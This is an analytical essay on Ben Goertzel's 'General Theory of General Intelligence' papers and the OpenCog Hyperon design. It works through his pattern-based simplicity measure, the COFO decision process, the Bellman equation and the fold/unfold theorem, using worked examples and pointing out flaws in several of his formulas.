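# Ben Goertzel's "General Theory of General Intelligence" papers and the design of OpenCog Hyperon

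## The papers and the ideas they start from

Ben Goertzel is an artificial intelligence researcher and the main designer of OpenCog, an open-source project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can handle at least as wide a range of problems as a person can. In 2020 and 2021, working with the SingularityNET Foundation in Hong Kong, he posted a series of papers meant to provide a mathematical basis for the project's new version, OpenCog Hyperon. His central claim is that methods as different as logical inference, evolutionary search and clustering share a common form. He argues that, under certain conditions, a computer can run them all with the same two operations on a shared store of knowledge.

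Hyperon is the fourth in a series of systems, after Webmind (1997 to 2001), the Novamente Cognition Engine (2001 to 2008), and OpenCog, which began in 2008 with the release of Novamente's source code. Each earlier system had some practical uses, and Goertzel says his experiments with them aimed more at understanding the problem than at impressive results. He developed the theory alongside the software. In three linked papers, *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), he already proposed a general principle for feasible AGI and described a partly built OpenCog design that controlled virtual pets. In 2014 he published *Engineering General Intelligence*, a book of some 900 pages written with Cassio Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller.

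The 2020 papers supply parts for the later synthesis. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) defines what makes one thing simpler than another. Goertzel posted it in April and replaced most of its formulas and theorems in August. *Folding and Unfolding on Metagraphs* (December 2020) covers the data structure that OpenCog uses, and *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (December 2020) covers reasoning from contradictory evidence. *Patterns of Cognition* (February 2021) argues for a common form for OpenCog's algorithms. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (April 2021) combines all of these ideas in a wider account of mind, intelligence and ethics.

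Goertzel likens that last paper to "a carefully structured annotated bibliography" of his own earlier work, and refers readers to the originals for the full arguments and equations. The paper reports no new experiment. Its case rests on definitions, theorems from the earlier papers, and Goertzel's judgement of what was learned from the prototypes. He acknowledges that nobody yet has a theory that could guide the design of an AGI as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft.

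### Mind as a set of patterns

Goertzel calls his view of mind patternism, which he set out at length in his 2006 book *The Hidden Pattern*. A pattern, loosely, is a simpler way of producing something. The rule "every even number up to a million" is a pattern in the list of those numbers because it is far shorter than the list but produces all of it. In patternism, a system's mind is the set of patterns in that system, together with the patterns that arise between it and the other systems it deals with. The set is fuzzy, so patterns can belong to it to different degrees.

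On its own, this excludes very little, since a crystal is full of patterns too. Goertzel narrows it by describing intelligence as, in part, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, where "complex" means rich in patterns. An intelligent system recognizes patterns in the world and in itself, especially patterns in which procedures tend to achieve which goals in which circumstances.

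Goertzel starts his engineering project from a philosophy of mind, patternism, because he thinks the evidence about intelligence is thin and lopsided. Researchers know the mammalian visual system especially well, partly because vision experiments on monkeys are relatively easy to run, and he thinks this helps explain why neural networks are so markedly hierarchical. He acknowledges that engineering can succeed without settled philosophy, since solid-state physicists have made many new materials without settling what matter is. He takes a middle course, using mathematics as a bridge from philosophy to engineering, and grants that there are gaps at both ends. In my view, patternism also makes no prediction that an experiment could contradict.

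It gives a designer questions to ask instead, such as which kinds of pattern a system learns most easily and how it finds patterns in itself.

### Measuring a pattern

To turn this into mathematics, Goertzel needs a number for how simple a thing is. His earlier work left that number open. In the simplicity paper, Goertzel starts with a collection of elements and some operations that combine two elements into a new one. Every element and every use of an operation has a cost. The cost of a thing x, written σ(x), is the lowest total for which the operations can produce it from two parts y and z:

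σ(x) = the minimum of [σ(y) + σ(z) + cost of combining y and z], over all combinations that yield x

Program length and running time both fit this scheme. The pair (y, z) is a pattern in x if producing x from it costs less than x itself, and the intensity of the pattern is the share of the cost that it saves:

intensity = (cost of x − cost of producing x from y and z) / cost of x

Suppose x has a complexity of 1,000 units, the two parts have a total complexity of 200, and combining them adds 50. The total is 250, and the intensity is (1,000 − 250) / 1,000 = 0.75. If the total were 1,000 or more, the intensity would be zero or negative and there would be no pattern.

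Goertzel uses two sets of operations in these formulas. A basic set fixes the cost of x, and a larger set, which includes the basic one, is available for combining y and z. With only one set, the cost of x would already be the lowest cost of producing it, so no combination of y and z could cost less and no pattern could have a positive intensity. In his example of an image file, the basic operations place pixels next to one another, so the cost of the image is roughly its number of pixels. The larger set adds copying, arithmetic and conditional instructions, and a compression program that uses them to rebuild the image counts as a pattern in it.

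Intensity therefore depends on which operations someone allows and how much complexity they assign to each. Goertzel accepts this, and points out that the choice of programming language can matter a great deal to a system with limited time and memory, even if, as theorists often reply, it changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed constant. He recommends using several measures of simplicity and preferring hypotheses that no rival can beat on one measure without losing on another. But the patterns in a system, and therefore its mind as patternism defines it, stay indefinite until someone chooses the operations and the complexity of each.

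### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel also derives his main design principle, cognitive synergy, from limits on time and memory. He argues that a system with these limits and the kinds of goals people have needs different kinds of memory for facts, procedures, sense impressions, past episodes, goals, and what deserves attention. Each kind of memory needs its own learning process, and each process runs into searches too large to finish. In cognitive synergy, the processes share intermediate results so that one can help another when it is stuck.

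In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), Goertzel defines a process as stuck when it can find no next step that would, with high probability and high confidence, bring the system significantly closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. For example, a system may have concluded that Bob is nice and need to work out whether he is helpful. Logical inference may reach the answer only with a lot of computation. It may take less computation to translate the premise into the terms of an evolutionary program search, find the answer there, and translate it back.

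Goertzel expects synergy between two processes when translating between their internal languages takes few resources but the languages still differ. If the processes work in nearly the same way, they will fail in the same places, and if they have nothing in common, they cannot use each other's half-finished work.

An engineer could in principle test this by recording how often exactly one of two processes is stuck in a running system. Goertzel gives a formula for an index of this but reports no measured value. He states the main claims as conjectures and describes his account of how OpenCog's processes would help each other as somewhat "hand-wavy". Synergy is therefore a plausible but unproven premise of the 2021 papers.

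### Metagraphs and the Atomspace

The practical argument for a common data structure is that one process can take over another's unfinished work only if both can read it. Goertzel chose the metagraph as this structure.

A metagraph is a graph whose links can join any number of items and can point to other links or to whole subgraphs. In an ordinary graph, each link joins two nodes. In a metagraph, a single "gives" link can join three nodes, such as Anna, Boris and a book. A "doubts" link can then run from a Clara node to the "gives" link itself, and another link can run from a "Monday" node to the subgraph containing all of these. The Atomspace is the metagraph in which OpenCog and Hyperon store knowledge, programs and intermediate results, and its nodes and links are called Atoms. Goertzel's older papers use "hypergraph" or "generalized hypergraph" for the same structure; he switched to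 "metagraph" because he found it less awkward.

The folding paper makes the idea exact by assigning a type to each link, or edge, and to each of its targets, the slots where it can attach to something else. The "gives" edge might have slots for a person, an object and another person. Each slot also has a position number, and slots with the same number are unordered, as the two slots of a "siblings" edge would be. Two slots can connect only if their types match or one type is a special case of the other, so a slot for a person fits a slot for an employee but not one for a book.

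Edges acquire a direction once their free slots fall into inputs, outputs and "lateral" targets, which are neither. One edge might lead from a city to its country, and another from a country to its currency. Connecting the output of the city edge to the input of the currency edge makes a metapath, a route through the metagraph from city to currency. Goertzel builds larger structures with a few constructors, adapted from Jeremy Gibbons's 1995 work on directed graphs:

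- *Edge* makes a single edge from a list of types and positions.
- *Beside* puts two metagraphs next to each other without joining them. The result has the inputs of both and the outputs of both.
- *Connect* joins outputs of one metagraph to inputs of another wherever the types allow it.

One minor constructor supplies an empty metagraph, and another swaps the targets of an edge. The constructors obey simple laws. Regrouping a row of metagraphs set side by side, or a chain of connected ones, doesn't change the result. Connecting A to B and C to D and then setting the two chains side by side gives the same metagraph as setting A beside C and B beside D and then connecting the pairs. Because of these laws, a programmer can define an operation on a whole metagraph by defining what it does to a single edge and to each way of combining parts. The folds and unfolds later in the argument depend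 on this.

### From distinctions to metagraphs

Goertzel also wants to ground the metagraph in experience, so he starts from the act of telling things apart, which G. Spencer-Brown made the foundation of logic in *Laws of Form*. *Distinction Graphs and Graphtropy* (Goertzel, 2019) links two observations when an observer *cannot* distinguish them. An observer who cannot tell shade A from shade B, or B from C, may still tell A from C, so the links need not sort the observations into non-overlapping groups. In the *General Theory*, Goertzel adds further layers: nodes that group observations into concepts, weighted links between concepts, links between links and between whole graphs, and links for order in time. With these he can represent decision trees and, from them, programs.

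Statements also need truth values. Because an observer's evidence can conflict, Goertzel starts from four values: true, false, both and neither. Averaging over many possible situations turns them into two numbers, one for the evidence for a statement and one for the evidence against it. The logic is paraconsistent, meaning that a reasoner cannot derive every statement from a single contradiction, as it could in classical logic. Goertzel shows how to rescale the two numbers into the probability and confidence that Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), OpenCog's reasoning system, attaches to a statement.

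Much of the expressive power in this construction comes from the types of node and link that Goertzel adds. The construction shows that logic and programs can be built on an observer's distinctions, but not that a mind has to be built that way, which Goertzel does not claim. A metagraph could equally describe a neural network that stores nothing in metagraph form. He uses one structure both to describe a mind and to hold its knowledge because this is convenient. A system whose memory has the same form as the description of its workings can more easily reason about itself and guide changes to itself. He concedes that a system could do these things without using the same structure for both purposes.

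### The route down to Hyperon

The *General Theory* begins with a highly abstract definition of intelligence from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define an agent's intelligence as the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Each additional bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's weight. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI-tl pursues reward by searching through all programs up to a given length and running time before every action. No real computer could carry out that search for any interesting length.

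Goertzel then narrows the problem. He replaces the set of all environments with the goals and environments an agent is likely to meet, and divides the agent's success by the resources it uses. He replaces exhaustive search with decision processes that build new candidates from ones already found. He then assumes algebraic properties that would let those processes run as folds and unfolds over a metagraph, and adds features of human life, such as having a body and communicating with others who share the same surroundings. The narrowing ends with Hyperon, which has the Atomspace, a few learning algorithms that work on it, and a control process that chooses actions in pursuit of several goals. Two later chapters return to general questions about consciousness and ethics.

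Each step adds an assumption, and Goertzel acknowledges that engineers could implement the same ideas in other designs. The link to Hyperon depends on whether the algorithms OpenCog already used fit the form of decision process he describes.

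## Six cognitive algorithms written as one decision process

Goertzel's route from an ideal agent to OpenCog's algorithms begins with the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Take an agent π that acts in an environment μ, where the rewards can never add up to more than 1. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that the agent can expect there, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. The agent's universal intelligence is

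Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

An agent must perform well in many environments to score well. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels in one complicated environment and fails in many trivial ones. They also accept that nobody can compute the score exactly, since no program can compute K. They justify giving simple environments more weight by Occam's razor, a justification that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects.

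Goertzel replaces the simplicity weighting with two others. One, ν(μ), reflects how likely the agent is to meet an environment, and the other, γ(g, μ), how much a goal g matters there. The result is "pragmatic general intelligence":

Π(π) = the sum of ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g), over environments μ and goals g

The sum covers only the time spans over which it makes sense to judge each goal. In the "efficient" version, which divides by the resources used, an agent that earns 0.8 with 100 units of computation scores 0.008, and one that earns 0.6 with 20 units scores 0.03. But an agent that earns 0.01 with a tenth of a unit scores 0.1, beating both while achieving almost nothing. Goertzel also suggests treating low resource use as one goal among several, which would not rank that agent first.

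A few years earlier, Goertzel and Monroe had objected in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that measures like Legg and Hutter's depend on who defines complexity. They suggested that much of intelligence may consist in finding the right language for describing the world. The pragmatic version still has this dependence, now in its weightings ν and γ. In the 2021 papers, Goertzel describes what these weightings should favour for human-like minds but gives no numbers.

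AIXI-tl, Hutter's exhaustive program search, shows how much computation the ideal requires. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) gives its computation time as on the order of t × 2^l, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time allowed to each program. At 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, it would run about 10^30 programs for every decision. Hutter also requires each program to estimate its own future reward. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* explains that an estimate counts only if a blind search through possible proofs finds a proof of it. Goertzel's summary omits this requirement.

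### Greedy and farsighted decisions

Goertzel scales this ideal down to a discrete decision system (DDS), which runs through stages t = 1, 2, …, n. At each stage it is in a state s_t and takes an action x_t from those available. The action earns an immediate reward p_t(s_t, x_t), and a transition function g_t gives the next state, s_(t+1) = g_t(s_t, x_t). If f_t(s_t) is the highest total reward obtainable from that point on, then

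f_t(s_t) = the maximum of [p_t(s_t, x_t) + f_(t+1)(s_(t+1))], over all available actions x_t

This is the Bellman equation. Dynamic programming solves it by starting at the last stage, where only the immediate reward matters, and working backwards. When chance affects the outcome, the second term becomes an average over the possible next states.

An example adapted from Legg and Hutter shows why the equation is useful. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for 1 point or climb for 0. From the top, it slides down on its next move and gets 16 points. With one move left, being at the bottom is worth 1 and being at the top is worth 16. With two moves left, resting is therefore worth 1 + 1 = 2 and climbing is worth 0 + 16 = 16, so climbing is better. A greedy agent compares only the immediate rewards, 1 and 0, and stays at the bottom forever. Greedy choice takes little computation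 and often works, but it has no safeguard against cases like this one.

### One step of COFO

Combinatory-operation-based function optimization (COFO) is a DDS that seeks high values of a function F by combining candidates already found. Its state is a dataset D, which lists the candidates tried so far and the value of F for each. Given D, some candidates could still turn out to be among the best few per cent, and these form the set of promising candidates, M. Goertzel describes a step as follows:

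1. Sample two candidates x and y and a combining operation C, favouring choices that seem likely to give a promising result.
2. Form the new candidate z = C(x, y) and compute F(z).
3. Add z and its value to D, which gives the new state.
4. Count as the reward the information gained about where high values of F lie.

Suppose that 1,000 equally likely candidates could still be near the top. The uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If one evaluation cuts the number to 250, it reduces the uncertainty by 2 bits. A disappointing value can reduce it as much as a good one if it rules out enough candidates.

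Goertzel's formal version of this has two faults. He measures the guidance in D by the entropy of M (the spread of the remaining possibilities) and explains that low entropy is good, but then writes of maximizing it. This looks like a slip, since he later describes the aim as reducing entropy. The more serious fault is that his formula puts a candidate in M if *any* function that agrees with the data would place it near the top. Some such function exists for every untried candidate, however contrived, so M would hardly shrink. The definition needs to weight functions by their plausibility. Goertzel introduces a prior probability over functions that could do this, but leaves it out of the formula for M.

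COFO also depends on an assumption about the problem itself:

P(C(x, y) is in M, given that x and y are in M) ≫ P(a random candidate is in M)

In words, combining two promising candidates is far more likely to produce another promising one than choosing at random. For example, if one in a hundred random candidates is promising, one in five combinations might be. This is plausible for programs built from reusable parts but false for a combination lock, where splicing two wrong codes together is no better than guessing. Goertzel accepts that methods like these are probably of little interest when averaged over all computable goals and environments, because brute force would do better in many of them. He hypothesizes that they work well in our physical universe and for goals relevant to people. One could check this for OpenCog by recording how often each operation succeeds on promising inputs,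 but Goertzel gives no such rates.

The system can use probabilistic inference instead of plain sampling to choose x, y and C. That inference may itself be a COFO process with a different function to maximize, so these processes can nest. The nesting has to end at some level in a guess that takes little computation, or the system would never act.

COFO grew out of Probabilistic Growth and Mining of Combinations, an idea Goertzel published in 2016. Goertzel and Monroe explained the following year that it divides cognitive processes into three kinds: forward growth combines elements into new ones, backward growth searches for elements that could produce a target, and diffusion spreads some quantity between neighbours. Each growth process is a series of random choices about what to grow next. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, the system sets the odds for those choices by searching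 its own history for patterns that link past actions to progress on its goals. COFO adds an explicit function to maximize, a record of that function's values, and a reward for every step. These additions let Goertzel use the Bellman equation.

### Clustering four points

Agglomerative clustering starts with every item in its own cluster and merges clusters two at a time. In Goertzel's version, the state is the current clustering, an action merges two clusters, and the reward is the resulting rise in quality. Take the points 1, 2, 9 and 10, and let

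quality = −(sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its cluster) − 3 × (number of clusters)

The first term penalizes loose clusters, and the second penalizes the number of clusters. With four single-point clusters, all the distances are zero, so the quality is −12.

The first merge can join any of six pairs. Joining 1 and 2 gives a cluster with mean 1.5 and squared distances of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Three clusters remain, so the quality is −0.5 − 9 = −9.5, and the reward is 2.5. Joining 9 and 10 gives the same reward. Joining 2 and 9 gives squared distances of 24.5 and a quality of −33.5, and the other three merges are worse.

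If the system first joins 1 and 2, the best second merge is 9 with 10, which brings the quality to −1 − 6 = −7 and earns another reward of 2.5. A last merge would put all four points in one cluster with mean 5.5. The squared distances from that mean would add up to 65, the quality would fall to −68, and the reward would be −61. A greedy system that can stop will therefore stop at the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10}.

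The two rewards of 2.5 add up to 5, the total rise in quality from −12 to −7, as the Bellman equation requires. Whenever the reward is a change in quality, the total depends only on the system's starting and ending states. Greedy choice finds the best clustering here, though it isn't guaranteed to in general. We can check this by hand because there are only 15 ways to cluster four points. With twenty points there are about 52 trillion, but a greedy system would compare at most 1,330 merges.

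### Logical inference, forward and backward

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) can reason in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from known statements and looks for interesting conclusions. The function F measures how interesting a statement is, and the state is a set of statements with their F values. An action consists of choosing two premises and an inference rule, drawing the conclusion, and scoring it. The reward is the information gained about how to find interesting statements.

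Goertzel offers surprise as one measure of interestingness, meaning how much information a conclusion adds to its premises and the system's background knowledge. If a detective has eight equally likely suspects, a conclusion that narrows them to four is worth one bit, and a further conclusion that narrows them to two is worth another. The whole chain, from eight suspects to two, is worth two bits, so its interest equals the sum of its steps. Goertzel needs this additivity for the Bellman equation, and he notes that it holds only if the stock of knowledge stays constant during the inference.

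Backward chaining starts from a question. Suppose the system wants to know whether Bob is helpful. Its state is a branching diagram with that statement at the root. Each statement that the system has worked on carries the rule used to derive it and leads down to its premises. At the ends of the branches are statements that it has yet to support, or that it can estimate directly from data. An action goes like this:

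- The system picks an unsupported statement, here "Bob is helpful".
- It picks premises and a rule that would yield the statement with high confidence, perhaps "Bob is nice" and "nice people are helpful".
- It estimates the truth of the statement from them and attaches the premises below it, where they may need support in turn.

The reward is the information gained about the statement at the root. The strength (estimated probability) and confidence that PLN attaches to a statement together represent a distribution over possible probabilities. If the strength for Bob stays at 0.5 but the confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the step still earns a reward because the estimate is now much better supported.

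The question can also be *who* is helpful. The diagram then holds descriptions instead of complete statements. An action is a search for properties, such as being nice and having free time, that make a person likely to be helpful. Branches end in particular people who fit, and the reward measures progress towards showing that someone fits the description at the root.

In both directions, the difficulty is choosing the premises. A million statements and ten rules give about ten trillion possible first steps. Goertzel proposes using PLN to infer which premises and rules look promising, reusing what it learned in similar cases, or building a large model of which choices work in which contexts. He expects the model to be more efficient than solving the Bellman equation explicitly.

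### Evolution, attention and pattern mining

The other three algorithms take less explaining.

| Algorithm | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary learning | A population of candidate solutions | Cross two candidates or mutate one, then measure the fitness of the result and add it to the population | Information gained about where fitness is high |
| Attention allocation | Atoms, each with an importance value | Move some importance from one Atom to another linked to it | Benefit to the whole system in the near future that is due to the two Atoms |
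| Pattern mining | The patterns found so far | Extend a pattern, rate the result and add it to the collection | Rise in the total quality of the collection |

OpenCog's program-evolution system, MOSES, adds a second layer to evolutionary learning. It keeps separate populations of programs, and each action at the upper layer copies a successful population, deletes a failing one, or lets one evolve further. Attention allocation uses two values for each Atom. Short-term importance guides how much processor time the Atom gets, and long-term importance guides whether it stays in working memory.

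The six algorithms have less in common than the name COFO suggests. All six clearly share the looser form of the DDS, but only forward chaining and evolutionary learning use COFO's standard reward, which is information about where high values lie. Backward chaining is rewarded for information about one statement's truth, and clustering and pattern mining are rewarded for a rise in quality. Mutation and pattern extension work on one candidate instead of combining two, and attention allocation combines nothing. Goertzel says that the right reward may vary with the application, but the choice affects behaviour, because a system can be rewarded for an instructive failure only if the reward is for information rather than quality.

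### How well the Bellman equation fits

Goertzel recognizes that a goal made up of immediate rewards is a very special case. "Never do the same thing twice" is not such a goal, because whether an action is a repeat depends on all earlier actions. His account of attention allocation requires the benefit due to a chain of Atoms to equal the sum of the benefits due to each Atom. He says that this generally works with standard measures of causation, but does not derive it. Suppose that two facts together save the system 10 units of work and that either is useless alone. A measure that credits each fact with what would be lost without it counts 20 units. A rule for dividing credit would fix this, but the designer has to supply it.

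Even where the rewards do add up, Goertzel says that solving the equation by full dynamic programming would be intractable in most realistic cases, and "insanely expensive" for attention allocation. OpenCog instead spreads importance between neighbouring Atoms by a fairly simple formula, which he describes as a crude but computationally light approximation to the optimal path. He doesn't bound the error or compare the result with the exact answer on a problem small enough to solve. So it remains an open question how closely any of the six algorithms approximates its ideal.

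A learning system also changes its own memory, and the equation then no longer holds. Suppose a reasoner earns a large reward at stage 3 for a surprising conclusion, then discovers at stage 8 that the source was a forgery. By its present knowledge, the earlier reward should have been close to zero, so the system has maximized a total that it would now calculate differently. Goertzel writes a modified equation in which the value of a stage depends on both the stage before it and the stage after it. Dynamic programming works backward from the last stage, which the new equation does not allow, and Goertzel concedes that the equation has no similarly elegant solution.

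Goertzel keeps the ordinary equation as a first approximation and suggests treating small departures from it as random variation. He hypothesizes that large-scale thinking on limited resources generally depends on arranging situations where the ordinary equation applies. That may be right for routine inference, but it is harder to accept when a system learns something important, because its earlier calculations are most likely to need revising then.

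### Whether the form is too general

Almost any procedure can be described as a DDS. In long division, the state is the working so far, the action is to write the next digit, and the reward is 1 if the digit is correct. A DDS can also handle goals that depend on the past if each state contains the whole history. Hutter defines states this way to relate his ideal agent to the Bellman equation, and as a result no state ever occurs twice. Goertzel considers the same approach and remarks that it arguably removes most of the framework's value. Goertzel's *Bridging AGI Theory and Practice with Galois Connections* (2023) adds reinforcement learning and probabilistic programming to the list of algorithms, which makes the form look more useful but also less selective.

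Goertzel's own papers define the reward for moving importance between two Atoms in two ways. In February 2021, it was the benefit the two Atoms brought to the system. By April, it was how much closer the move brought the importance values to the true usefulness of spending time and memory on each Atom. Both versions describe the same software, and the form of the decision process does not determine which is right.

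Goertzel replies that the framework is not vacuously general, because the algorithms he cares about have an especially short and simple expression in it, "much more so than would be the case for arbitrary computational algorithms". This is a good kind of answer because it could turn out to be false. One could check it with his own theory of simplicity, by fixing a set of basic operations and comparing how simply they express these six algorithms with how simply they express, say, a sorting routine or a method for solving linear equations. He reports no such measurement.

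The six algorithms will naturally have short descriptions in a language designed around them, so a fair comparison would fix the operations first and then try learning algorithms that Goertzel did not have in mind. It would also have to account for the difficulty of the sampling step. The instruction to choose x, y and C "in a manner that is estimated likely" to succeed takes one line in every description, but for PLN, carrying it out involves most of the difficulty of reasoning. Goertzel says that the common form gives little direct help in making the algorithms efficient, and values it mainly as a basis for analysis. The best argument for it would then be a result that holds for every algorithm of this form, and he proposes one for the case where regrouping a chain of combining operations leaves the outcome unchanged.

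## When a cognitive algorithm can be run as an unfold and a fold

Goertzel calls combining operations that allow such regrouping mutually associative. The central theorem of *Patterns of Cognition* is that a computer can run any COFO process built on them as an unfold and a fold, he argues. An unfold builds a structure from a seed, and a fold reduces a structure to a result piece by piece. He relies on two theorems by the computer scientists Shin-Cheng Mu and José Nuno Oliveira, who study how to turn a description of the best answer into a program that finds it.

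### Describing the best answer

For whole numbers, x ÷ y is the largest z for which z × y is no more than x. Mu and Oliveira (2010), in *Programming from Galois Connections*, write this definition as a single equivalence:

z × y ≤ x exactly when z ≤ x ÷ y

With x = 17 and y = 5, the whole numbers z that satisfy z × 5 ≤ 17 are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same numbers satisfy z ≤ 17 ÷ 5, because 17 ÷ 5 is 3 in whole-number division. This is an example of a Galois connection, a pair of functions f and g for which f(z) ≤ x exactly when z ≤ g(x). Each function is then an adjoint of the other. Phillips separately proposed a more general kind of adjoint pair as a basis for intelligence in *A General (Category Theory) Principle for General Intelligence* (2017), because such pairs link routes that reach the same result with different amounts of effort.

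One adjoint is often much easier to work with than the other. For example, we can prove that (n ÷ m) ÷ d equals n ÷ (d × m) by turning the divisions into multiplications. A number z is at most (n ÷ m) ÷ d exactly when z × d × m ≤ n, which holds exactly when z is at most n ÷ (d × m). The two quotients are equal because the same numbers are at or below each of them.

To turn a description into a program, Mu and Oliveira split the problem in two. The easy part, E, lists the candidates, and the hard part, R, ranks them. Their "shrink" operator, written E ↾ R, keeps only the candidates that are at least as good as all the others. For 17 ÷ 5, E gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, and shrinking by "greater than or equal to" leaves 3. Listing every candidate takes too long in large problems, so their two theorems give conditions under which a program can discard candidates as it runs.

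### Discarding candidates early

The greedy theorem concerns a step S that combines partial results and may have several possible outcomes:

fold(S ↾ R) ⊆ fold(S) ↾ R

The program on the left keeps only the best outcome of each step. The one on the right generates everything and chooses at the end. The sign ⊆ means that any answer from the first is also a correct answer for the second. The theorem holds if R is transitive and

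S · F(R°) ⊆ R° · S

Here R° is the reversed ranking, F applies it to the parts that S combines, and the dot joins two steps, with the right-hand step first. The condition is that if S can make something from worse parts, it can make something at least as good from better parts. Mu and Oliveira call this monotonicity.

Without it, a greedy choice can fail. Suppose someone has to pay 6 with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A greedy payer takes the 4 first, because it leaves the least to pay, and then needs two 1s, for a total of three coins instead of the two 3s that would have been enough. Owing 2 after the first coin looks better than owing 3, but paying 2 takes two more coins and paying 3 takes only one.

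Dynamic programming avoids this by finding the best answer to each smaller problem. In the second theorem, T° splits a problem into parts, h combines the solutions, and μX marks a program X that calls itself:

μX.[(h · F(X) · T°) ↾ R] ⊆ M, where M = (fold(h) · fold(T)°) ↾ R

Both expressions run from right to left. The program on the left splits the problem, calls itself to solve the parts, combines the solutions, and keeps the best. In M, fold(T)° is a fold run backwards, which makes it an unfold. M therefore splits the problem all the way down, combines everything, and chooses only at the end. Besides a transitive ranking, the theorem has two conditions:

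- h · F(R) ⊆ R · h, so that better parts always combine into a whole that is at least as good.
- dom(T) ⊆ dom(F(M)), so that every way of splitting a problem leaves parts that have best answers of their own.

To pay 6, the first coin can be a 1, a 3 or a 4, which leaves 5, 3 or 2. The best payments of those amounts take 2, 1 and 2 coins, so the totals are 3, 2 and 3, and the program chooses two 3s. Monotonicity holds because adding one coin to each of two payments never changes which has fewer coins.

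Mu and Oliveira's 2010 version requires h to be a function, with one result for each input. Goertzel cites the 2012 journal version, *Programming from Galois connections*, and quotes the theorem with a combining step that may have several results.

Goertzel's claim that the greedy theorem's monotonicity condition basically makes the objective function convex is misleading. The number of coins in a payment is a sum, which is convex, yet greedy choice can still fail to minimize it. Mu and Oliveira's example of successful greedy choice is a program that returns the longest opening stretch of a list whose items all pass some test. It works for any test, and convexity has no obvious meaning there. Goertzel seems to have hill climbing in mind, which moves from one complete candidate to another, while a greedy fold extends an unfinished one. He acknowledges that his condition fails in nearly all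 real uses of evolutionary programming, where greedy search is only a rule of thumb.

### Folds and unfolds on a metagraph

Most work on folds concerns lists and trees. In *Folding and Unfolding on Metagraphs*, Goertzel extends them to metagraphs, using the constructors that put metagraphs side by side or connect them end to end. A programmer defines a fold by choosing a value for the empty metagraph, a value for each kind of edge, and two operations that combine results, one for each constructor. To count the targets of all edges, the programmer assigns 0 to the empty metagraph, assigns each edge its number of targets, and uses addition for both operations. Folding a three-target edge connected to a two-target edge then gives 5.

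The two operations must obey the same laws as the constructors, which is why associativity matters. A chain of three connected edges contains no record of which two were joined first, so both groupings must give the same result. Subtraction would fail, because (8 − 3) − 2 is 3 but 8 − (3 − 2) is 7.

Associativity alone doesn't guarantee that a fold has a definite value, however. Suppose a fold adds the costs of connected metagraphs and takes the larger cost of metagraphs side by side. Both operations are associative. Now suppose a chain of two edges with costs 1 and 5 is beside another with costs 5 and 1. Adding along each chain first gives 6 and 6, so the result is 6. Taking the larger cost in each side-by-side pair of edges first gives 5 and 5, which add up to 10. The fold gives two different values for what the constructors treat as the same metagraph.

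An unfold uses the same kind of equations in the opposite direction, to build a metagraph from a seed. An unfold followed by a fold is a hylomorphism. Whole-number division is a simple one: starting from 17, the unfold subtracts 5 repeatedly to make the chain 17, 12, 7, 2, and the fold counts three subtractions. Goertzel also defines versions with memory:

- A *histomorphism* is a fold in which each step can use the results of all earlier steps. The coin problem needs this, because the best payment of 6 depends on the best payments of 5, 3 and 2.
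- A *futumorphism* is an unfold in which each step can use all the earlier intermediate results.
- A *chronomorphism* is a futumorphism followed by a histomorphism.

The memory consists of trees that record which metagraph came from connecting which two others.

In the 2020 paper, a chronomorphism is an unfold followed by a fold, and the reverse order is called a metachronomorphism. Both 2021 papers describe a chronomorphism as a fold followed by an unfold, and the introduction to *Patterns of Cognition* also swaps the names histomorphism and futumorphism. The dynamic programming theorem needs the 2020 order, because a program has to split a problem before it can combine the solutions. The reversal may come from reading the formula for M from left to right. Mu and Oliveira also put the fold first when they describe a hylomorphism as "a fold followed by the converse of a fold".

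### The theorem and its proof

Goertzel's theorem is that a chronomorphism can implement any COFO decision process whose combining operations are mutually associative. His proof takes one paragraph. If the operations are mutually associative, he argues, the system can carry out a chain of combinations in any order, including the order of a fold. The combining phase is then a fold, so the dynamic programming theorem applies, and storing intermediate results supplies the memory. (Strictly, associativity permits regrouping but not reordering: joining strings is associative, but "ab" and "ba" differ.)

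The proof needs the operations to be monotonic, but Goertzel doesn't show that they are, and associativity doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a program has to choose 3 or 5 and multiply it by −2, aiming for the largest product. Multiplication is associative, but a program that keeps only the larger number, 5, ends with −10, when 3 would have given −6.

Clustering has the same problem, although merging clusters is clearly associative. If we score the points 0, 2, 3 and 5 with the earlier formula, but with a penalty of 5 per cluster instead of 3, a greedy system first merges 2 and 3, the closest pair, and then adds one of the outer points. It stops there with a quality of about −14.7, although the clusters {0, 2} and {3, 5} score higher, at −14.

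Without monotonicity, a system can probably still generate the combinations with an unfold and evaluate them with a fold. This is not very informative, since Goertzel's 2020 paper describes hylomorphisms as able to organize "arbitrarily complex recursive computations". The more useful claim is that the system can discard inferior partial results along the way and still end with the best answer. That requires monotonicity, which has to be checked separately for each algorithm and each measure of quality.

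The operation must be associative if the system regroups the steps or if the data structure does not store the grouping. A tree records which parts were combined first, so a fold that keeps this grouping can use any operation, even subtraction. The diagrams that PLN builds in backward chaining record their grouping in the same way.

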